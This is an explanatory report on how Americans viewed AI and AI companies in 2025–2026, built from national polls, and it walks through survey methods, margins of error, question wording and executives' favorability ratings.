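# Public hostility toward AI and AI companies in the United States in 2025: what polls and anecdotes do and do not show

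## What hostility to AI can mean and how surveys measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) had worked in the background for years, in spam filters, maps and voice assistants, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that replies to typed questions and requests in fluent text. Google, Microsoft and Meta soon released their own chatbots and built AI into existing products such as web search, office software and messaging apps. Some Americans sought out the new tools, while others encountered them because an employer required it or because AI-written answers now appeared at the top of their search results.

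*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025), a report from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that 47% of U.S. adults had heard or read a lot about AI as of June 2025, up from 26% in 2022. Only 5% had heard nothing at all. Before asking, Pew told respondents that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do," and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples (Pew Research Center, 2025). This description is broad, so Americans who answer questions about "AI" may be thinking of a chatbot, a face scanner or something from a film.

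### Six things that people call hostility

Reports of a backlash tend to put very different reactions under one word. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, an essay from 2026, begins with students who booed Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt for praising AI in a commencement speech. He then cites a survey in which adults expected AI to be bad for society, a poll on whether people would accept a data center (a warehouse of computers that runs AI) in their neighborhood, and the decline of trust in technology companies. Each of these could be true without the others. Six things are worth keeping apart:

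1. *Worry* is a feeling about what AI may bring. Pew measures it by asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.
2. *A negative judgment of AI's effects* is a belief, and people can hold it quite calmly. The polling firm YouGov asks for it directly: YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) has a question on whether the effects on society will be positive or negative.
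3. *Distrust of companies* is about the motives and power of the firms. It can sit beside a liking for what they make. In 2018, 55% of Americans thought tech companies had too much power and influence, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*, yet 74% told Pew Research Center in the same period that the major companies' products had done them personally more good than harm.
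4. *Anger* is hotter than worry, and a survey has to offer it separately to find it. Pew did so in 2015 on the subject of the federal government. As Pew Research Center's *How government compares with other national institutions* records, 22% were angry and 18% basically content, which leaves most of the country in between, mainly among the merely "frustrated." A poll on AI that offers only "concerned" cannot pick up that difference.
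5. *Hostile action* means doing something: insulting a person who uses AI, boycotting a product, damaging a machine, joining a protest. Pollsters can ask people what they would do, but better evidence comes from sales, votes, police reports and attendance.
6. *Salience* is how much the issue matters to people next to everything else on their minds. Plenty of Americans could dislike AI and never think of it between one survey and the next.

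A hypothetical respondent shows how someone can seem hostile to AI on one measure and not on another. Marlene is 58 and keeps the books for a plumbing company in Ohio. She uses a chatbot every week to tidy up letters to customers. She also worries that her grandson will never learn to write a letter himself, so she tells Pew that she is more concerned than excited. Asked about AI's effects on society, she picks "somewhat negative", but asked about her own life, she would say AI has been a help. She has no opinion of OpenAI, isn't angry at anyone, and would never protest. If a pollster asked her to name the country's biggest problem, she would say prices. A reporter who had only her answer to Pew could count her as part of a backlash, even though she regularly uses AI.

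Some people use AI regularly and still expect it to harm society. When YouGov polled 1,112 adult citizens at the end of June 2025, about 32% used AI tools at least weekly, and 27% of those weekly users expected AI's effect on society to be negative. Weekly users with that expectation were therefore roughly 9% of all adult citizens.

### Who answers the questions

Most figures on American opinion about AI come from panels, which are groups of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Pollsters build them in two ways.

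Pew uses a probability panel, meaning that chance decides who is invited. It draws households at random from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails each one a letter with a small payment. The adult with the next birthday is asked to take part. Most members then answer online; in the June 2025 survey that Kennedy and colleagues analyzed, 181 of the 5,023 respondents answered by telephone. The people who accept are not necessarily a random sample of those invited, though. Only about 11% respond to the recruitment surveys, and the cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who later declined or dropped out, is 3%.

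YouGov runs an opt-in panel, which any adult living in the United States can join. Members earn points that they can exchange for small sums of money. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the firm chooses which members to invite to each survey so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, race, education and voting. This is quick and cheap, but its accuracy depends on members resembling people who haven't joined. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that in a 2021 test against official statistics, opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for probability panels.

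Both kinds of pollster then weight the responses, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 500 college graduates, but a representative sample would contain 350. The pollster corrects this by counting each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes. Polls about AI may still be skewed by comfort with computers, since people who enjoy online surveys may be more comfortable with software than other people are. Pew's weighting traits include how often people use the internet. The traits YouGov listed with its June 2025 poll include age, race, education, party and past votes, but not internet use.

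### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population, because chance puts a few too many worried people into one sample and a few too few into the next. The margin of error is the usual size of that difference. If pollsters repeated the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is

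margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of people interviewed and p is the share who gave a particular answer, written as a fraction. The square root gives the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth, and 1.96 stretches that distance until it covers 95% of samples. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin.

For YouGov's sample of 1,112 people, the 95% margin of error at p = 0.5 is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,112) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. YouGov published a margin of about 4 points.

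The missing percentage point comes from weighting. When some people count several times as much as others, the result depends on fewer opinions than the headcount suggests, so chance affects it more. Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect. When the average weight is 1, a standard approximation is 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, which measures how unequal the weights are. YouGov's *Immigration and Tourism Changes* (2025), a May 2025 poll of 1,129 people on another subject, gives that standard deviation as 0.909, so the design effect is 1 + 0.909², or about 1.83. The plain formula gives a margin of 2.9 points for 1,129 people, and multiplying by the square root of 1.83 raises it to 3.9, the margin YouGov published. By the same reasoning, the 1,112 people in the June poll gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 600.

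Polls that recruit at random can also have wider margins of error than their sample sizes suggest. AP-NORC (2025), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported a margin of 4.0 points for 1,158 adults, compared with about 2.9 for a simple random sample of that size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports its design effect, 1.67, alongside its margin of error, a practice more pollsters might adopt.

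| Poll | People | Margin by the formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | 1,112 | 2.9 | about 4 |
| AP-NORC, June 2025 | 1,158 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | 5,023 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

A poll's published margin of error applies to the whole sample, and the margins for smaller groups within it are wider. Pew's was 1.6 points for all adults but 4.2 for those under 30. The margin also covers only chance error, leaving out errors caused by misleading wording, by people whom no invitation reached and by people who refused. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) estimates that the true error is on average about twice the published one. For an opt-in panel, even the margin for chance assumes that the weighted volunteers behave like a random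 sample.

### Trackers, middle options and open-ended questions

A tracker is a question that a pollster repeats in the same words, so that a different answer points to a change in opinion and not in the question. Because chance affects both polls, the margin of error for a change is wider than the margin for either poll. If each poll has a margin of 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. One YouGov tracker asks people how they feel about advances in AI and lets them tick as many feelings as they like. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025), 54% ticked "cautious," 47% "concerned" and 44% "skeptical." About a year later, in YouGov's *AI* (2026), the first two figures were the same and "skeptical" had fallen to 38%. That six-point drop is barely larger than 5.7, and one pair of polls like that is only weak evidence of a change. Pew Research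 Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends looking for a run of polls that move in the same direction.

Many AI trackers offer a middle option, but its meaning varies. YouGov's "neither positive nor negative" fits people who expect little from AI either way. Pew's "equally concerned and excited," which 38% of adults chose in June 2025, covers both people with strong feelings in both directions and people with hardly any, and the percentage doesn't show how many there are of each. If Pew dropped the option, those people would have to pick a side, and the share "more concerned" would rise without anyone having changed their mind.

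Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, which researchers then sort into categories. They help measure how salient an issue is, because respondents have to think of it themselves. After the 2008 election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% when it was on a list of five issues, but only 35% named it when there was no list, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. Similarly, more people should say they care about AI when it is on a list than when they have to bring it up themselves. However, people skip open-ended questions more often than questions with listed answers.

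### Why the general public stands in for "non-technical" people

Much of the talk about hostility to AI concerns "ordinary" or "non-technical" Americans, as opposed to people who build or study the technology. Surveys rarely identify who is non-technical. The nearest measures are education, how often a person uses AI, and occasionally a question about the person's job. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), half of employed people said their work involves computers "a lot," a group that includes non-technical workers as well as programmers. Education does track worry to some extent (54% of adults with a high school diploma or less were more concerned than excited in June 2025, against 43% of those with postgraduate degrees), but many people with degrees, such as lawyers and nurses, don't work in technology.

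So this evidence uses the general public as a substitute for people who aren't software or AI specialists. This changes the results little, because specialists are only a few percent of adults. If they made up 3% of a sample and were all enthusiastic about AI, removing them would raise a result of 50% worried to about 52%, a change within the margin of error of nearly every poll here.

### How Americans greeted earlier technology

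Worry about a new technology means more if earlier ones did not provoke it, and two old Pew surveys give a point of comparison.

In April and May 1999, interviewers for Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999) read people a list of recent changes and asked whether each had been for the better, for the worse, or had not made much difference. Of the 789 people asked about the internet, a random half of the sample, 69% said it had been for the better, 18% said for the worse and 7% said it had not made much difference. Slightly more, 71%, said email had been for the better, and 87% said so of the computer in a question about the whole century. Respondents did not approve of everything new. Only 48% approved of nuclear energy, 21% of telemarketing and 15% of the cloning of sheep. Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* shows that 75% of people under 50 thought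 well of the internet, but only 51% of those 65 and older did.

In a 2015 Pew survey, 71% of Americans said technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and 17% said a negative one. Of the ten non-government institutions Pew asked about, only small business rated higher, at 82%. Large corporations in general were at 33%. Republicans and Democrats had broadly similar views of technology companies.

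Krugman uses both surveys to argue that the present hostility is not the usual suspicion of anything new. He has a good case on the internet, since a lead of 69% to 18% is far too large to be sampling error. But the 1999 question was about a change that people had already lived with for some years, while pollsters mostly ask about AI's future, which leaves more room for fear. Pew also asked people in 1999 to judge effects, so the 1999 figures include no equivalent of its later question about concern and excitement.

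The 2015 figure is a weaker baseline for AI because much of the goodwill had faded before ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center found that the positive share fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, with similar declines in both parties, while the negative share nearly doubled to 33%. ChatGPT came out three years later, so some of the distrust that AI companies faced in 2025 predated it.

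## What national surveys found in 2025

Five polling organizations asked Americans for an overall judgment of AI between April and August 2025, and all five found more people leaning against it than for it. But the negative share varied widely, and two polls taken only a month apart put it at 31% and 50%.

The earliest figures are in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for which interviewers reached 1,562 adults on randomly dialed landlines and cell phones. Gallup (2025), in partnership with Bentley University, surveyed 3,007 members of its probability panel in May, a month before the Pew survey that Kennedy and colleagues analyzed. YouGov polled 1,128 adult citizens in mid-August. For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the online polling firm Civiqs questioned about 89 members of its panel every day from late April to late August, 10,890 interviews in all,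 and used a statistical model to turn the answers into daily estimates for registered voters. The Civiqs figures below are the estimates for August 27, not averages over the four months.

| Poll | Dates in 2025 | What people judged | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | April 3–7 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their "day-to-day life" | 44% | not offered | 38% |
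| Gallup | May 5–12 | Whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| Kennedy and colleagues | June 9–15 | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned or more excited | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| YouGov | August 14–16 | Whether AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits | 36% | 20% | 25% |
| Civiqs | April 26–August 27 | Whether AI is "a good thing or a bad thing" | 44% | 12% | 35% |

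The results differ partly because the polls offered different answers. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 57% did, while Quinnipiac offered only the two sides. But Pew also had a middle option and still recorded 50%. The bigger difference between Gallup and Pew is that Gallup asked what AI does and Pew asked how it makes people feel. Gallup's heading, "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good", made its finding sound worse than it was, because it is true only of the 43% who took a side.

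Quinnipiac's result is closer than it looks. The margin of error for the gap between two answers in the same poll is

margin = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.44, 0.38 and 1,562 people, that comes to 4.5 points. Weighting, which Quinnipiac's published margin of 2.5 points seems to leave out, would push it higher. A 6-point lead for harm over good is therefore only just outside what chance could produce. (The lead was much larger by March 2026, when Quinnipiac University (2026) found 55% expecting more harm and 34% more good.) Pew's gap of 40 points leaves no such doubt.

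Pew also asked about risks and benefits separately, which helps distinguish people who see no use in AI from people who see a use but still fear it. It found that 57% of adults rated the risks to society high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that high. Another 41% rated the benefits medium, and 18% rated them low. Since 15% rated both risks and benefits high, 42% saw high risks without high benefits, and 10% saw high benefits without high risks.

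Larger majorities express concern when pollsters name a particular danger. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives results from a Reuters poll of 4,446 adults on a probability panel, taken on August 13–18. It found that 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 67% thought its consequences would escape human control. In the same poll, 77% worried about political chaos that rival countries might cause with AI, according to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* Quartz reported that on broader questions, 58% said AI could put the future of mankind at risk, but only 47% said it was bad for humanity. At least one adult in ten therefore saw AI as a possible risk to mankind's future but did not say it was bad for humanity.

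### What people would let AI do

Most of these worried people were willing to use AI. In Pew's June survey, 73% said they would let it assist them with day-to-day tasks, 60% "a little" and 13% "a lot." The other 27% would not let it help at all.

Answers also varied widely by task. Pew asked how large a role AI should play in each of ten areas. At least a small role was acceptable to 74% for forecasting the weather, 70% for searching for financial crimes and 66% for developing medicines. Majorities wanted AI to play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God (73%), judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) or making decisions about how to govern the country (60%). Answers to Quinnipiac's poll also differed by area. On medical advances, 59% expected AI to do more good than harm and 24% expected more harm than good, while on education 54% expected more harm than good.

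People were especially uneasy about AI being used to make decisions about them. Only 23% told Quinnipiac they would be comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, 27% with loan applications and 30% with job applications. Yet 53% were comfortable with the police using it to identify suspects. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people see policing as protecting society. Another possible explanation is that most respondents expect to apply for a loan someday but don't expect to be a suspect.

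In June 2025, 57% of respondents also told Pew they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it is used. In October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

Nearly all of these responses are best described as wary. A person who accepts AI in weather forecasting but refuses it in insurance claims is setting limits, and someone hostile to AI would be unlikely to let it help with daily chores. Only a minority of respondents chose the most negative answers available. Of the voters Civiqs surveyed, 18% called AI "very bad," and 28% did not trust it to be safe at all. Even these answers are judgments of a technology, and no question in the table let respondents say they were angry.

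Gallup did ask about anger in a separate survey of people aged 14 to 29. Alberto's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, a newsletter's compilation of polls, reports that in 2026, 31% felt angry about AI, nine points more than a year earlier, and 22% felt excited, 14 points fewer. This implies that in 2025 about 22% were angry and about 36% were excited. The 2025 anger figure is the clearest sign of hostility to AI itself in that year's surveys, but it covers only young people, and more of them were excited than angry.

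### The reasons people gave

Pew asked the 57% of adults who saw high risks from AI to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. One woman wrote that people seek "the path of least resistance" and that overcoming obstacles forms character. The next most common reasons were damage to accurate information (18%), the difficulty of controlling AI (17%) and its use for crime or other harmful purposes (11%). These are percentages of those who saw high risks, so about 15% of all adults (0.27 × 0.57) gave the leading reason. Among the 25% who saw high benefits, 41% mentioned efficiency, mainly saving time.

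Civiqs asked its panel a different question, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It used AI to help sort 4,565 answers, and staff reviewed the results. It counted each person once, under the concern they expressed most strongly, whereas Pew could count one answer in several categories.

| Main concern about safety | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and mistakes | 21% |
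| Malicious use | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Lost jobs and other social or economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI acting on its own, as in the *Terminator* films | 8% |
| Privacy | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental damage | 2% |
| Cheating and harm to education | 1% |

Loss of skills ranked first among the concerns in Pew's survey and fourth in Civiqs's. The most likely reason is the wording. Pew's phrase "risks for society" brings to mind how people will live, while Civiqs's word "unsafe" brings to mind a product that fails. Civiqs also worded its question as if AI were unsafe and left out the few people who said it wasn't, so its percentages cover only people who had a concern.

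In the Reuters poll, 71% of respondents were concerned about permanent job losses and 61% about the electricity that AI consumes. When Civiqs asked people to describe a concern in their own words, 9% wrote mainly about jobs and the economy and 2% about the environment. Some of that difference is inevitable, because people with several concerns may name only one. Still, it suggests that many Americans agree with a worry about AI when a pollster mentions it but don't often think about it otherwise.

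Few of these reasons are complaints about anyone in particular. Some Civiqs respondents did express distrust of the companies, mostly in answers about control and regulation, where they accused the firms of chasing profit and neglecting safety. One wrote, "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me." Such remarks are the closest the written answers come to hostility, and they come from a small part of the sample.

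### Who was more negative

Women were more negative about AI than men in every poll that reported results by gender. In Pew's survey, 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac found that 51% of women and 37% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the Civiqs poll, 70% of women and 61% of men said they did not trust AI to be safe.

Quinnipiac found an even wider gap by income. In households earning under $50,000 a year, 59% expected more harm than good and 26% expected more good. In households earning over $200,000, 30% expected more harm and 60% more good. Blue-collar workers expected more harm than good by 54% to 29%, while white-collar workers expected more good than harm by 52% to 36%. These differences may reflect who expects to gain from AI at work, but the poll cannot separate that motive from education or experience with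 the tools.

On Pew's headline question, adults with a high school diploma or less were more often concerned about AI than those with postgraduate degrees. But they were less likely to rate either its risks (51% against 61%) or its benefits (20% against 33%) as high, and about one in six weren't sure about the risks, compared with one in twenty postgraduates. More schooling seems to go with firmer opinions, both positive and negative. On Civiqs's question about safety, distrust was 64% or 65% in every educational group.

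Polls differed on which age group was more negative about AI. Pew found more concern among people 65 and older (56%) than among those under 30 (47%), and Quinnipiac found baby boomers more negative than Generation Z. In Gallup's survey, however, the youngest adults were the most likely to say that AI does more harm than good. One explanation is that Pew and Quinnipiac asked about daily life, where young people have found AI useful, while Gallup asked about its effects in general. Other answers fit the idea that young Americans were often relaxed about AI in their own lives but pessimistic about its effects on others. In Pew's survey, 61% of adults under 30 said that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and older. In Quinnipiac's, 64% of Generation Z said that AI would do more harm than good in education.

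Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, counting independents with the party they lean toward. In a separate Pew survey in March, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Much of that gap is probably because a Republican was president.

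### The public and the experts

Sex, education and income are only rough proxies for technical knowledge. Pew came closest to separating specialists from everyone else by asking 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024, and it published the comparison in April 2025. Alberto reports that 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 35% expected a negative one. Among the experts, 56% expected a positive effect and 15% a negative one.

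Experts and the public differed more in optimism than in alarm. Experts were 39 points more likely than the public to expect good results, while the public was 20 points more likely than experts to expect bad ones. Among the public, 48% gave neither answer.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the comparison with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Only 13% of the public would trust AI with an important decision, compared with 51% of the experts. Nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. Some of that gap may exist because people don't always notice when a product uses AI.

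Pew compared AI experts with the general public, which includes most programmers and any network engineer who has never trained an AI model. The experts have also built careers on AI, so they have both knowledge of it and a stake in its success. Both points suggest that the gap between technical workers in general and everyone else is narrower than 56% to 17%. White-collar workers in Quinnipiac's poll viewed AI favorably, but less so than the experts, which is consistent with a narrower gap.

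According to Wiblin's summary of the findings, neither the experts nor the public trusted the government or the companies to regulate AI.

### Companies and the people who run them

Gallup asked, "how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Of those surveyed, 3% said "a lot," 28% "some," 41% "not much," and 28% "not at all." The question covers every business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket, not just the firms that build it. In the same survey, 43% trusted businesses some or a lot to act in the best interest of society, about 12 points more than the 31% who trusted them that much to use AI responsibly. Most of the distrust would therefore have been there without AI.

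When Quinnipiac asked respondents whether the people and organizations leading AI's development represented their interests, 54% said they didn't know enough to answer, 37% said no, and 5% said yes. Even among those who used AI tools very often, 46% didn't know enough. A larger share, 73%, thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, but that is a fairly mild complaint.

Public Policy Polling surveyed 541 registered voters by text message and landline on June 3–4 for its *National Survey Results* (2025). Of these, 74% had an unfavorable opinion of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, including 43% who had a very unfavorable one. Fewer voters, 50%, had an unfavorable opinion of OpenAI's Sam Altman, mainly because fewer had a view of him at all. Another 14% had a favorable opinion of him and 36% were not sure.

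The poll's sponsor was an advocacy group that campaigns for curbs on large technology firms, and its press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *Three-quarters of Americans see through tech CEOs’ MAGA posturing* (2025), is openly critical of them. Some of the poll's questions were also worded against the companies. One asked about a tax to make them "pay their fair share," but it came after the questions about executives, so it cannot have affected those ratings. The introduction to the ratings might have, because the pollster described everyone as "executives of big tech companies" and began with Zuckerberg. Voters had rated four other executives by the time they got to Altman. A sample of 541 has a margin of error of at least 4.2 points, which is small next to Altman's net favorability of −36. His ratings of −16 among Republicans and −51 among independents are much less certain, since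 each rests on about 180 people.

Larger polls found a gap in the same direction, though usually a smaller one. At the end of January, Pew Research Center asked about Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the social network X. YouGov's *People and groups in the news* (2025) includes a November result for Musk, whom the June poll left out. The best check for Altman is Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 adults from the following spring.

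| Executive | Poll | Favorable | Unfavorable | Net favorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Pew Research Center, January–February 2025 | about 25% | about 67% | about −42 |
| Zuckerberg | Public Policy Polling, June 2025 | 15% | 74% | −59 |
| Altman | Public Policy Polling, June 2025 | 14% | 50% | −36 |
| Altman | Verasight, April 2026 | 18% | 28% | −10 |
| Musk | Pew Research Center, January–February 2025 | 42% | 54% | −12 |
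| Musk | YouGov, November 2025 | 35% | 53% | −18 |

These ratings come nearer to hostility than anything people said about AI itself. In June, more than twice as many voters were "very unfavorable" to Zuckerberg as called AI "very bad" in Civiqs's polling. But AI is a poor explanation for most of the dislike. Fortune (2020) reported Zuckerberg at −14 among 1,276 adults in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Amazon's Jeff Bezos was at +29 in the same poll, but Public Policy Polling had him at −45 by June 2025. Few people think of Bezos as an AI executive, so something other than AI must have caused much of that drop.

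Politics may explain some of the hostility toward technology executives. *Americans View Tech CEO Influence in the Trump Administration as a Negative* (Cousens, 2025) reported that in early 2025, 74% of Americans believed Musk and other technology executives had influence in the administration, and majorities thought their involvement was a bad thing. Opinion of Musk followed party closely. *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (AP-NORC, 2025) found that 57% of adults viewed him unfavorably in June, during his public quarrel with President Trump. Most Democrats had an unfavorable view, while Republicans were more positive. About a third of adults had a favorable impression of Tesla, compared with 72% for Toyota. Worry about AI, by contrast, was the same in both parties.

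Altman is a better test, because most people who have heard of OpenAI's chief executive know the name from ChatGPT. Verasight let respondents say they weren't familiar with Altman, and 31% did. Another 24% were neither favorable nor unfavorable. The change in net favorability from −36 to −10 shows that much of the 2025 reading could depend on people who gave a bad opinion of a technology executive when a pollster pressed them for one. It doesn't show that Altman became more popular, because the first poll covered registered voters, the second covered all adults, and the two offered different answers.

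## How the sample and the wording change the answer

Ratings of AI, like Altman's ratings, depend on the answer options a pollster offers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 for the research website Our World in Data. Roser accepted only pollsters who recruit people at random, weight their results to match the adult population and publish their full wording, so the comparison excluded every opt-in poll.

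Quinnipiac, Gallup and Pew had asked the same questions in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the new results on harm and good, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports those on concern and excitement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the results.

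| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | People | What they judged | Negative | In between | Positive | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 85% |
| Gallup | May 4–11 | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% | 81% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Impact on the U.S. over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 68% |
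| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% | 62% |
| ABC News (Ipsos) | October 9–13 | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% | 58% |

The Pew and Ipsos surveys are both sound, but a reporter could accurately cite Pew to write that critics of AI outnumber its fans by more than five to one, or Ipsos to write that the country is fairly evenly split.

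### What a middle option does

The three surveys with a middle answer are at the top of the table because the people who take a side in them are mostly negative. Gallup and Quinnipiac are the best pair to compare to see why, since both asked about harm and good. Without the middle answer, the negative share was 16 points higher and the positive share was 25 points higher. In 2025 the same two pollsters differed by 13 points on the negative share and 26 on the positive. It looks as if most people who say "equal amounts" would lean toward AI if they had to choose.

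That reading is shaky, though, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup asked about AI in general. NBC News avoided part of this problem in a March 2026 poll by asking the same 1,000 registered voters two questions. According to The Washington Times (2026), 46% had negative views of AI and 26% had positive ones. Asked whether the benefits outweigh the costs, 57% said no and 34% said yes. The negative share was 11 points higher on the second question and the positive share was 8 points higher, so the undecided split almost evenly.

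The people in the middle therefore don't reliably lean either way. But a middle option reliably makes the smaller camp look much smaller relative to the larger one. Suppose 55% of people would choose "harm" and 34% would choose "good" if they had to, and a middle answer draws 20 points from each. The result is 35% to 14%, so the ratio rises from 1.6:1 to 2.5:1 without anyone changing their mind.

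Polls can also identify people in the middle by asking about concern and excitement separately. Quinnipiac University did this in March 2026 and found that 80% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were at least somewhat excited. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both. Pew's 9% "more excited than concerned" includes such people only if their excitement is stronger than their concern.

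The answers a survey offers also matter. Fathom, an organization that promotes new ways of governing AI, surveyed 2,036 people in late summer 2025. Its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that 36% were excited, 33% were concerned and 27% felt an "equal mix." Pew's figures from that June were 10%, 50% and 38%. One reason for the gap is that Fathom offered "somewhat excited" and "somewhat concerned." A mildly enthusiastic person with a few worries could choose "somewhat excited" in Fathom's survey, but would probably have chosen "equally" in Pew's. Fathom also asked about AI in "products and services," which brings to mind things people have chosen to buy, while Pew asked about its increased use in daily life. The two samples also differed, and it is impossible to say how much of the gap each cause explains.

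Offering "neither" as an answer can have a still larger effect. When Ipsos (2026) asked in October 2026 which party people trusted to do a better job on AI, 26% chose Democrats, 19% chose Republicans, and 49% chose "neither." Fox News (2026) had asked registered voters a similar question in April. In that poll, 51% chose Democrats and 46% chose Republicans, so nearly everyone seemed to have a preferred party on AI.

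### What stays the same, and what doesn't

In all five surveys more people were negative than positive, and the strongest feelings were mostly negative too. Ipsos found that 17% of adults called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it "extremely" good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 21% expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country and 8% a very positive one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned and 6% very excited.

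Negative views of AI do not outnumber positive ones in every group. Among Republicans in the Ipsos poll, 51% said AI was good for society and 47% said it was bad. Among people in the Annenberg survey who had used AI many times in the past month, 29% were negative and 29% were positive.

It also does not hold for every question, despite the title of Roser's article. Ipsos also asked the same people whether AI was good or bad for them personally, and 50% said good and 49% bad. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll from November 2025 in which 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life but only 37% called it good for society. The people in each poll answered both questions, so the sample cannot explain the difference. Many Americans think AI is fine for them but bad for everyone else. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good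 in their own daily lives, which seems to contradict this. The wording may explain the difference, because Quinnipiac asked about AI's future effects rather than its current ones, as Fox did, and people may be content with the AI they have now but fear future versions.

Naming a product also improved AI's ratings, at least for a while. In July 2025, RMG Research asked voters whether "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. According to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), 48% said good and 28% said bad. By December, 41% said good and 40% said bad.

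A question's format can change the share of people on one side of an issue and barely affect the share on the other. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a survey that asked people to respond to a single statement, that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. In that survey, 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. The share favorable to AI is almost the same as in the NBC poll, but the unfavorable share is 20 points lower. People who think the benefits and risks are about equal could neither agree nor disagree in Verasight's survey, but had to pick a side in NBC's.

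Wording could not change people's answers this much if their opinions were firm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed most of its sample twice in 2026, about four months apart. For AI's expected impact on the country, the correlation between the two interviews was 0.64, where 1 means the answers lined up perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. Many people changed their answers, but they moved in both directions and the changes cancelled out, so the negative share of the whole sample fell by only about two points, well within the margin of error. Part of this movement is ordinary carelessness in filling out surveys, since people's reports of how often they used AI were hardly steadier, at 0.66.

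### The missing experiment

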